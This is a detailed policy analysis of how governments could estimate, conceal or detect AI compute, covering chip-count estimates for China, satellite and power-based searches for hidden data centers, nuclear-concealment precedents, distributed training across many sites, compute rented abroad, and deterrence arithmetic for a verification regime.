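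In ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated China's stock of AI chips from demand. By his count, the country's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. That makes a minimum of about 558,000 H100 equivalents. Many other chips are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs, so Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of the stock is in use at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total stock of 2.8 million.

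The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the total depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which Corvino took from conversations and published estimates. He considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent, 3.7 million at 15 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. He acknowledges that both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The demand method also can't detect a secret project, because nobody knows to include its work in the total. Corvino allowed 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-related and industrial AI, the number he was least confident in.

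Chinese officials have published their own figure for the country's AI compute, 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). A ChinaTalk reader pointed out the figure in a speech on a government website. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the estimates for chips inside China. It's unclear whether it includes smuggled or military hardware.

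Federal Reserve staff treat their data on China's AI clusters as a minimum because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure (Federal Reserve, 2026). Counting chips helps correct for this, since it includes clusters that nobody has located. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, chips inside China came to about 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The United States had around 14.5 million, assuming that its 72 percent share in customs and production data applies to the world total. The method is accurate enough to compare the two countries, because an error of a million H100e would not change which was ahead.

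### What Chinese analysts learn from American filings

American companies tell their investors a lot about their chips. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, it disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. It then reported its capacity each quarter, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined these figures with Nvidia's sales mix and the power each chip needs to estimate that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of only 758,000 to 805,000.

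The analysts checked their estimate of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's revenue. They calculated that at typical rental prices the fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. A Chinese analyst could do the same calculation without spies or satellites. Tesla directly told investors that it had 120,000 H100 equivalents for training in September 2025.

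Other owners' chips are harder to count. Amazon and Google also spend on warehouses, ordinary servers and their own chip designs, so their total capital spending is a poor guide to how many Nvidia chips they buy. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, slightly wider than its interval for all the chips smuggled into China. China's uncertainty about American chips is much smaller than America's about Chinese ones as a share of the total, but at least as large in H100e.

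Company filings also contain little information about who uses the chips. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. If the American government ran a secret project on rented servers, a public estimate could list every chip under its correct owner. The chip balance would show nothing missing, and Chinese analysts would need to learn what the customer was doing.

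## Searching for hidden data centers

An American analyst might conclude from chip counts that several hundred thousand H100e in China have no known location. The chips could be spread across ordinary server rooms around the country or concentrated in one building that the government is hiding. To find out which, the analyst has to search for such a building, whose owner may be actively working to prevent its discovery.

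### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a searcher could find for clusters of four sizes, assuming at first that the owners don't try to hide them.

| Cluster (H100e) | IT power | Cooling visible from above | Prospects if the owner isn't hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Satellites find it reliably |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Satellites find it in most cases |
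| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Analysts can rarely tell it from its neighbors |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign |

Data centers below about 10 megawatts are harder to detect because they use different cooling equipment. Cooling towers and their chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, where cooling towers would look out of place. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

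A 1-megawatt cluster can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on supermarkets and mid-size offices. A 100-kilowatt cluster's outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Even with a perfectly sharp photograph, an analyst would have no reason to pick out such a building.

Drones and aircraft can photograph buildings from the side and capture details a few centimeters across, which resolves some doubtful cases. But they too can photograph only the outside, and a government can keep them out of its airspace. They are therefore least useful against powerful states, which are also the most able to hide a large site.

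Power data also get less useful as data centers get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These ranges are probably too low, because the estimate missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. A utility looking for a small AI cluster would have to tell it apart from the other data centers.

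The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that study, Clymer's image classifier missed four sites, all with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cutoff could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies with better images may also find smaller sites than outside researchers can.

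### When the owner hides the site

Concealment makes all of these estimates worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. The chip balance can't rule them out either, because they expect it to leave around a million chips unaccounted for even after more tracing, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. They also say that researchers have barely studied how well a determined owner could hide a site, so their conclusion rests more on ignorance than on measurement.

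A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents still has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat, whether it is underground, in a building disguised as another kind of heavy industrial site, or on the seabed.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a training run on 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They found power and cooling manageable, since undersea cables already carry more than enough electricity and the water removes the heat. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and many common faults require somebody to clean or reconnect a cable by hand.

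A state could install many spares instead, but this would make the project slower and more expensive. Building on the seabed would also attract attention, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can track commercial ships by their transponders. Once the cluster was running, satellites probably couldn't detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised one on land.

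Agencies have tools besides photographs for finding underground sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that they already use several geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Once a site is operating, sensors can pick up sound, electromagnetic emissions, and vibrations from its fans and compressors. But the sensors have to be close to the suspected facility, and the owner may be able to muffle the signal. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm suspicions about a particular site, which has to be identified first.

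### Why false alarms swamp the analysts

Suppose that China has 50,000 buildings with enough space and power for 10,000 H100e, and that two of them contain hidden clusters. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for others.) Suppose also that an American agency has software that flags 90 percent of hidden clusters in satellite images and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary buildings.

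The software will flag about 1.8 hidden clusters on average and 500 ordinary buildings. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 500) = 0.36 percent

or about one in 280. If an analyst needs two weeks to investigate each building, a team of 20 will spend a year on the list. The software is wrong about only one ordinary building in a hundred, yet nearly everything it flags is a mistake, because ordinary buildings are so much more common.

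The obvious remedy is to check the flagged buildings against other evidence. The next table assumes that power data and a third source, such as intercepted messages, have the same error rates as the images, and that errors in the three sources are independent.

| Evidence used | Ordinary buildings left | Hidden clusters left, on average | Chance that a listed building is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,998 | 2 | 0.004% |
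| Images | 500 | 1.8 | 0.36% |
| Images and power data | 5 | 1.6 | 24% |
| All three | 0.05 | 1.5 | 97% |

Three mediocre sources can thus do together what none could do alone, but only if their errors are independent. An aluminum plant has heavy cooling and a steady power load, so it may pass both of the first two tests for the same reason. If 10 percent of the flagged ordinary buildings also pass the power test, 50 of them remain, and each remaining candidate has only a 3 percent chance of being real. An owner who disguises a cluster as an aluminum plant would exploit the same similarity, since analysts could mistake the cluster for a real plant.

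Each extra test also wrongly rules out some real sites. After all three, there is only a 53 percent chance that both hidden clusters are still on the list. An agency that has cut its list to one very convincing building may think it has succeeded while the other cluster keeps running.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. If a million buildings could hold 1,000 H100e, the same software would produce 10,000 false alarms from images alone, and the images would contain weaker clues.

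A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret too. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has one hidden cluster. If its search would find such a cluster 90 percent of the time, finding nothing cuts that chance to about 1 percent. If concealment has reduced the success rate to 50 percent, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. The agency may have no good way to tell which success rate applies, since it can't test its methods on sites it has never found.

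### People, messages and money

Agencies can avoid much of this screening if somebody tells them where to look. A tip about one valley or company reduces 50,000 candidates to a handful, and satellites are much better for examining a few places than for searching a country.

Insiders are also useful for finding small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programs could work even if a developer split its work among relatively small clusters, because employees would know about a cluster whatever its building looked like. But a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

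The chance that an insider reveals a hidden project depends heavily on how loyal its staff are. If a project employs 1,000 people for three years and one in 2,000 talks to a foreign government each year, the chance that at least one talks during the project is 78 percent. At a rate of one in 20,000, the chance falls to 14 percent. Outsiders don't know the real rate, and it surely varies with how a government chooses, pays and frightens its staff. Agencies also need other evidence to check a tip, because a spy may pass on a rumor in good faith or a defector may exaggerate to win asylum.

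Intercepted data traffic may provide little direct evidence of training. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy traffic of a training run, in which chips exchange their results, stays on the data center's internal network. External traffic, such as downloads of data or software, is modest and irregular, and an owner can suppress or disguise it. Messages between people are more promising, because a project has to recruit engineers, order equipment and report to officials. An agency that intercepts those messages can learn the project's purpose, which photographs and power measurements can't reveal.

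A data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' public statements and private records could also expose a site. A foreign maker of cooling equipment might know that it had delivered enough for 100 megawatts to an address where no data center is supposed to exist. But Chinese firms can supply most of this equipment, and the US government can't compel them to share their records.

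Financial records have the same limitation. At Horinger's cost per H100e, a cluster of 10,000 would cost nearly $800 million, which would be hard to move through foreign banks unnoticed. Purchases of smuggled chips often involve foreign banks and brokers. But a Chinese ministry that bought Chinese chips from a Chinese factory could keep the entire payment inside the country, and an American agency would then need access to Chinese systems or people to detect it.

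The smuggling cases give some idea of what investigators can learn from informants and paperwork. The indictments and investigative reports that Epoch AI collected described large diversions of chips, and no one needed satellite images of a data center to discover them. But a military project would leave fewer such traces than smugglers who sell to strangers.

How well the agencies are doing is secret. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that they develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that it sees a gap in their current abilities. In the online discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, one commenter guessed that espionage would have an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project. The guess assumed a world where detection would be easier because governments had already destroyed the factories that make AI chips and cared intensely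 about cheating.

### How long nuclear sites stayed secret

The history of nuclear programs is better evidence than guesses, because governments have spent decades trying to hide and find such programs. The table gives the approximate time from the start of work at each site until outsiders identified it or made it public.

| Program or site | Work began | Revealed | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
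| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An Iranian opposition group in exile |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2–3 years | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside, obtained by Israel |

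Iraq is the most worrying case. International inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, but they were there to check the material Iraq had declared, and they missed the enrichment work elsewhere on the site. Western agencies knew Iraq wanted a bomb but didn't expect it to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. In 1991 coalition aircraft bombed an enrichment plant at Tarmiya without understanding what it was for. The full program became known only because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

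The Iranian cases are more encouraging. Natanz and Fordow became public before either plant had begun to enrich uranium, and Western agencies had probably known about both for some time. American officials said in 2009 that they had spent several years watching Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain. The delays in the table may therefore be longer than the agencies took to find the sites.

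American intelligence officials said in 2008 that their analysts had noticed a puzzling building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, but could not identify it from satellite images. They could see none of the cooling equipment or heavy power supply that they expected at a reactor. They became confident that it was a reactor only after they received photographs of the interior, which showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, when it was close to completion.

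If a hidden cluster stayed secret for six years, as the Syrian reactor did, and took two of those years to build, like the buildings at Horinger, its owner could use it for the other four. In that time, the owner could complete several training runs and replace the chips at least once.

A large AI cluster should be easier to find than Al Kibar was, because it needs far more electricity and nearly all its chips come from a few companies. But enrichment plants and reactors can leave traces of uranium or plutonium that inspectors recognize years later, and a data center leaves nothing comparable. The table also omits any site that a state has kept secret to this day, so its average delay is probably too short.

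### A military complex in Beijing

China already has at least one giant construction site that could raise such suspicions. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese military was building a complex of about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing. American intelligence officials thought it would be a wartime command center. Satellite images showed deep excavations, and military experts believed these were for bunkers that could protect China's leaders in a nuclear war.

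*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that the complex has room for an enormous data center, and that its role as a command center may hide a second purpose or even the main one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The article acknowledges that no public evidence shows large-scale AI computing there, and it calls its own search for signs of a data center preliminary and non-specialist. It adds that China would conceal the evidence if such a project existed.

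That last point is true, but it makes the theory almost impossible to disprove, because visible cooling plants would support it and their absence would also fit it. Finding large power lines and chillers would not settle the question either, since a military headquarters has its own computers and an underground bunker needs ventilation. To tell the two uses apart, an analyst would need delivery records for AI chips, intercepted messages about training runs, or a source inside. Until such evidence turns up, a command center is the better explanation because it accounts for everything known about the site without assuming a secret project.

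### How much China could hide

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors, is the most detailed public attempt to quantify a secret project. It describes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. Both countries would control the supply of new chips together, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other could audit.

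The authors estimate, with 80 percent confidence, that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute out of this system before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median is about 1.5 million, more than Colossus 2 has today. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

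The estimate covers what China could acquire and doesn't account for the chance of detection afterward. China would still have to house the chips and power them for years. At one kilowatt each, 1.5 million H100e would need 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, compared with 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. Chips made in 2029 should need less, but they would still draw as much power as a large industrial complex.

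The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that a deal gives it access to Chinese records and sites. Without a deal, it would have no such access. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equals 1.4 to 8 percent of all AI compute sold worldwide by then, which is already above the top of the range in *AI 2040*. Most of those chips probably serve ordinary businesses, and a deal would help investigators trace them. Until there is a deal, the share that China could hide may well be larger than *AI 2040* estimates.

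They argue that a covert project would progress slowly because AI research depends on compute and the project would have little of it. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100e, while the visible projects use about 100 million for research, 200 times as much. The covert project would need 200 years to do what the others do in one if research speed were proportional to compute, or about 14 years if speed grew with the square root of compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that they calculated a hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

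The main objection is that Plan A makes all AI research public, so a covert project could read about every new method without having to discover it. Plan A accepts this risk and therefore calls for visible projects to improve mainly by adding compute, which a hidden project can't copy. It would also steer researchers toward advances that are hard to transfer, such as methods that work only on very large clusters.

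That defense works only if governments can hold back better algorithms. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would struggle to recognize an important advance before companies had copied it. The commenter would rather destroy chip factories, and adds that a covert project would suffer as its chips wore out, perhaps after about five years. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might bring a real one if everyone else had stopped making chips.

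## Compute spread over many sites or rented abroad

A government could hide an AI project by spreading the work over data centers that its rival has already photographed and taken for ordinary ones, or by renting chips in another country. An analyst might then know where every data center is and still not know that ten of them were training the same model.

### Why training usually stays in one place

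In a large training run, each chip uses its own slice of the data to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The chips then combine their adjustments and update the model before any can start the next batch. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow connection holds up the whole job, because the other chips sit idle until the last results arrive.

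Training a large model across distant sites would take far too long over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), exchanging one full set of adjustments would take about eight days. Training the model took roughly 235,000 updates, so at one exchange per update the run would last about 5,000 years. A developer who wants to use distant sites therefore needs either much faster links or far fewer exchanges.

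### Cables between campuses

Large companies can afford the faster links. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that they can train one model together. The campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft split the work between them because it could not easily find enough land and power in one place.

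A training run split between distant sites can lose little speed. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one Chicago data center and then with the chips divided equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the original speed. Nvidia kept the most frequent exchanges inside each building and sent data between the cities while the chips were calculating. According to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*, China Telecom kept more than 95 percent of the speed with a model of 175 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips and 120 kilometers of fiber.

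Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run on 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and the run would take at most 5 percent longer than on a single campus.

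China is also connecting its computing centers. In December 2025 a state-run newspaper announced a network of 55,000 kilometers of optical cable linking centers in 40 cities, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025). *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (Aliyeva, 2025) puts the network's efficiency at about 98 percent of a single computer's. That figure does not show how well the network would perform in a frontier training run, but it is a reason not to judge Chinese projects one campus at a time. Horinger and ten similar campuses together would have most of the capacity of Colossus 2.

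Every site in these examples is large enough for satellites to find, though an analyst can miss the connections between them. Construction along a highway might reveal a new cable, but Microsoft made part of its network from fiber it had bought years earlier for other purposes.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers without dedicated cables can let each site work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

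1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, such as 30, without contacting the others.
3. It then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites share these changes and average them.
5. They use the average, along with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared model. Every site copies the result and starts again.

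In symbols, with M sites:

Average change = (1/M) × sum over sites of (site's parameters now − shared parameters at last exchange)

Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 30. Sites can also compress each message by sending only the largest changes and rounding them coarsely. They save what they left out and add it to a later message. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had sites exchange updates every 30 steps and compressed each message by a factor of 146, so the sites sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step.

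The resulting model is somewhat worse. Between exchanges, each copy adapts to its own data and drifts away from the others, and their average is not quite as good as one model trained throughout on all the data. Charles and colleagues measured this as an increase in pretraining loss over ordinary training. With eight copies, the increase was 3.9 percent for a tiny model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than in ordinary training.

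Offsetting even a small rise in loss can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs about 1.5 times as much compute to get an equally good model. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one site.

The original method also made fast sites wait for slow ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by having a central program collect changes from whichever sites are ready. Sites can drop out and rejoin, or use different generations of chip. In tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, training this way on eight groups of chips matched ordinary training. The method could also use spare chips in distant places for part of the day, so a project could borrow capacity from data centers that really do serve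 customers.

### How large the demonstrations are

The largest training runs over slower connections are still small by frontier standards. The table compares three of them with Nvidia's test on a fast link.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 340 billion | 2 | Fast long-distance link | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 110 Mbps up, 500 Mbps down | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
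| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | 4 | 2,000–5,000 Mbps | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on such links |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips computing about 82% of the time |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a Google DeepMind training run that used data centers in four American regions. In a simulation of eight data centers, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training. In separate experiments, models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

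Covenant-72B is the most striking case because its participants were strangers who could join or leave at any time. It scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centers on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues note that the two models used different data and training methods. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, argues that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looked old-fashioned by 2026.

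At full strength the run used 160 Nvidia B200s, or about 400 H100e. It took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of a 10^26 run. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale. It doubted that the start-ups and volunteers in this field could gather enough chips this decade, but a government that already owns enough chips wouldn't need to recruit contributors.

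*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models large training runs spread over many small sites. The experiments behind its efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. Its estimates for hundreds of copies of much larger models are extrapolations and could be too high or too low.

### Ten sites of 1,000 chips

Ten copies are within the range that researchers have tested. Suppose a government has 10,000 H100e and wants a model as good as an ordinary 10^26 FLOP training run would produce. It can put all the chips in one building or divide them among ten towns.

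One building would need about 290 days at 40 percent utilization. For ten sites, Epoch AI's rough rule (1.5 times the compute for each eightfold increase in sites) gives a penalty of

1.5^(log 10 ÷ log 8) = 1.57

so the same chips would need about 450 days.

| | One site of 10,000 H100e | Ten sites of 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 290 days | 450 days |
| H100e needed to finish in 290 days | 10,000 | 15,700 |
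| IT power | 10 MW | 1 MW each |
| Cooling visible from above | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital |
| Load the utility sees | Like a paper mill's | Like a cold-storage warehouse's |
| Training traffic | Inside the building | Partly between the sites |

An extra 160 days is a serious disadvantage in a race. By Rahman's calculation, chips and methods are now improving and budgets growing so fast that any training run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later. But the delay may be shorter than the table suggests. In experiments by Charles and colleagues, the penalty shrank as models grew. With dedicated fiber as good as Nvidia's, the ten sites would finish in about 300 days.

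Spreading the compute over ten small sites makes the observer's job much harder. Suppose a search has a 10 percent chance of recognizing each site as an AI data center. It then has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, but on average it finds only one, with 1,000 H100e. That site alone would need almost eight years for the training run, so the analyst would have good reason to dismiss it.

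Data exchanges between sites are another clue, since computing in a single building doesn't require them. But an outside observer would see only encrypted data, and low-communication methods keep the amount modest. Rahman judges that monitoring internet traffic would probably not work against a capable developer.

Dividing the chips further would make each site harder to see but raise the cost. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over very small sites with 100 Mbps connections would require about three times the hardware spending of a run at a single site. A government trying to escape satellites would probably not divide its chips nearly that far, because analysts already struggle with 1-megawatt sites.

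### Work that is easier to spread

All these figures concern pretraining, the part of development that needs the most communication. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as separate jobs, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data, which the company can assign to different sites on its network.

Reinforcement learning is easy to split between sites. One group of machines has the model attempt problems, and another uses the scored attempts to improve it. The machines making attempts don't have to exchange data with each other, and according to Epoch AI they can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the American start-up Prime Intellect, more than 800 scattered machines contributed attempts to help train a model with 32 billion parameters. They used four times as much compute as the machines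 doing the central training.

The main burden of spreading training over many sites is sending out the updated model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver in about nine minutes. Developers still seem to prefer a single site when they can get one, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 at one site.

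AI agents can work even further apart. A site needs only enough chips to run one copy of the model, and the copies can send each other text, code and results instead of parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, worry most about an intelligence recursion, which is among the easiest activities to disperse. The 10,000 AI researchers they imagine in one could run in hundreds of ordinary data centers. Some of these researchers' experiments would be training runs that work best on tightly linked chips, but most of their thinking would not need such close links.

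### Chips in other countries and in orbit

Chinese companies already do some of their AI work outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips amount to about 37,500 H100e, nearly half as much as Huawei has running at Horinger, and could complete a 10^26 run in under three months. This is legal because American law restricts selling such chips to China but not renting them out elsewhere.

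Estimates of the total compute China rents abroad are rough. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, finds that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips rented abroad implies an increase of 57 percent, with a range from a third to 100 percent.

ChinaTalk suggests another way to infer how much compute Chinese AI services use abroad, by comparing the compute they need with the compute China has. But its estimate of demand is so imprecise that the amount abroad could be anywhere from 100,000 to 3.8 million H100e.

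Satellite images can't show who is using a data center's chips. From a photograph of the data center in Japan, an analyst would correctly add its chips to Japan's total and assign them to a Japanese company. Chinese analysts have the same trouble with OpenAI and Anthropic, which, Epoch AI notes, get almost all their compute from cloud companies.

Cloud companies' customer records would fill much of this gap. A provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, and whether fast links connect the chips. An analyst could use these facts to distinguish between a laboratory that has reserved 15,000 chips in one block for five years and a bank that rents 50. The records would be less useful against a customer who used front companies or several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among clouds to splitting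 bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Bank regulators deal with split deposits by combining reports from many banks, and governments would have to combine cloud companies' records in the same way.

The United States can get such records much more easily than China can, because many of the providers are American or operate in friendly countries. It could also have a provider cut off a suspicious customer, which it cannot do with chips that China owns. China has no comparable power over the American companies that rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

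A data center in orbit would be easy to find but as hard to interpret as one on the ground. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need about 25,000 square meters of solar panels that convert 30 percent of sunlight into electricity, an area larger than three soccer fields. Radar and telescopes can track far smaller objects, and the area of the panels limits the computing power, much as a grid connection does on the ground. But an observer can't tell whether the chips are training a model or processing weather images, or whether the satellite's owner has rented them to someone else.

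### Buying and staffing dispersed chips

A project that spreads its chips over many sites has to buy at least as many chips, and usually more, which is why Rahman considers chip tracking especially effective against dispersed training. In the ten-site example, finishing in 290 days takes 5,700 more H100e than it would at a single site, which adds about $450 million at Horinger's cost per H100e. A project that rents compute instead leaves records of its contracts and payments with a company that may answer to another government.

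For now, though, chip counts are too imprecise to reveal 15,700 missing H100e. They will be a much stronger check if governments can trace most chips to an owner and a location.

Ten sites also need ten sets of technicians. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a site with 1,000 chips would have an interruption about every two days, so somebody would have to be on call at each one. If a project of 1,000 people hired 200 more for this work, and one person in 2,000 talked to a foreign government each year, the chance of a leak within three years would rise from 78 to 83 percent. Many of the extra staff would have little to reveal, since a technician who replaces cables in one town may never learn that the other nine sites exist. But the researchers, managers and purchasing officers know what the chips are for, and a dispersed project needs at least as many of them as a concentrated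 one.

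## Judging whether watching keeps the standoff stable

An American agency may be almost sure to notice a new gigawatt campus in China but have little chance of recognizing ten small sites that train one model together. China's leaders will weigh what they might gain from a forbidden project against the risk of getting caught, so the agency can't predict from its odds of detection alone whether they will start one. The risk matters to them only if the United States can catch them while there is still time to act.

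### When cheating pays

In a simple model, a threat deters a state from cheating if

p × C > G

where p is the chance that the rival catches the project in time, C is what the rival's response would cost the cheating state, and G is the gain that the cheating state expects. It gains only if nobody stops it, so

G = (1 − p) × q × V

where V is the value of success and q is the chance that an undisturbed project succeeds. Take V as 100 units, q as one half and C as 50 units. Cheating then pays unless p is above 50 percent. If C is only 10 units, p has to be above 83 percent.

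A low C is realistic for MAIM because its main threat is to wreck the project. In a passage from a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. A state that cheats and fails would then be little worse off than one that never tried. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, concludes that a strong enough threat would probably have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

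A state that cheats successfully may escape punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Setting aside a fixed cost, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds D × (1 − π) ÷ π, where D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If D is 100 units and π is 10 percent, the strike has to be worth more than 900 units. The AI version assumes that the winner dominates its rival in every domain, so nobody can retaliate afterward and any response has to come before the project succeeds.

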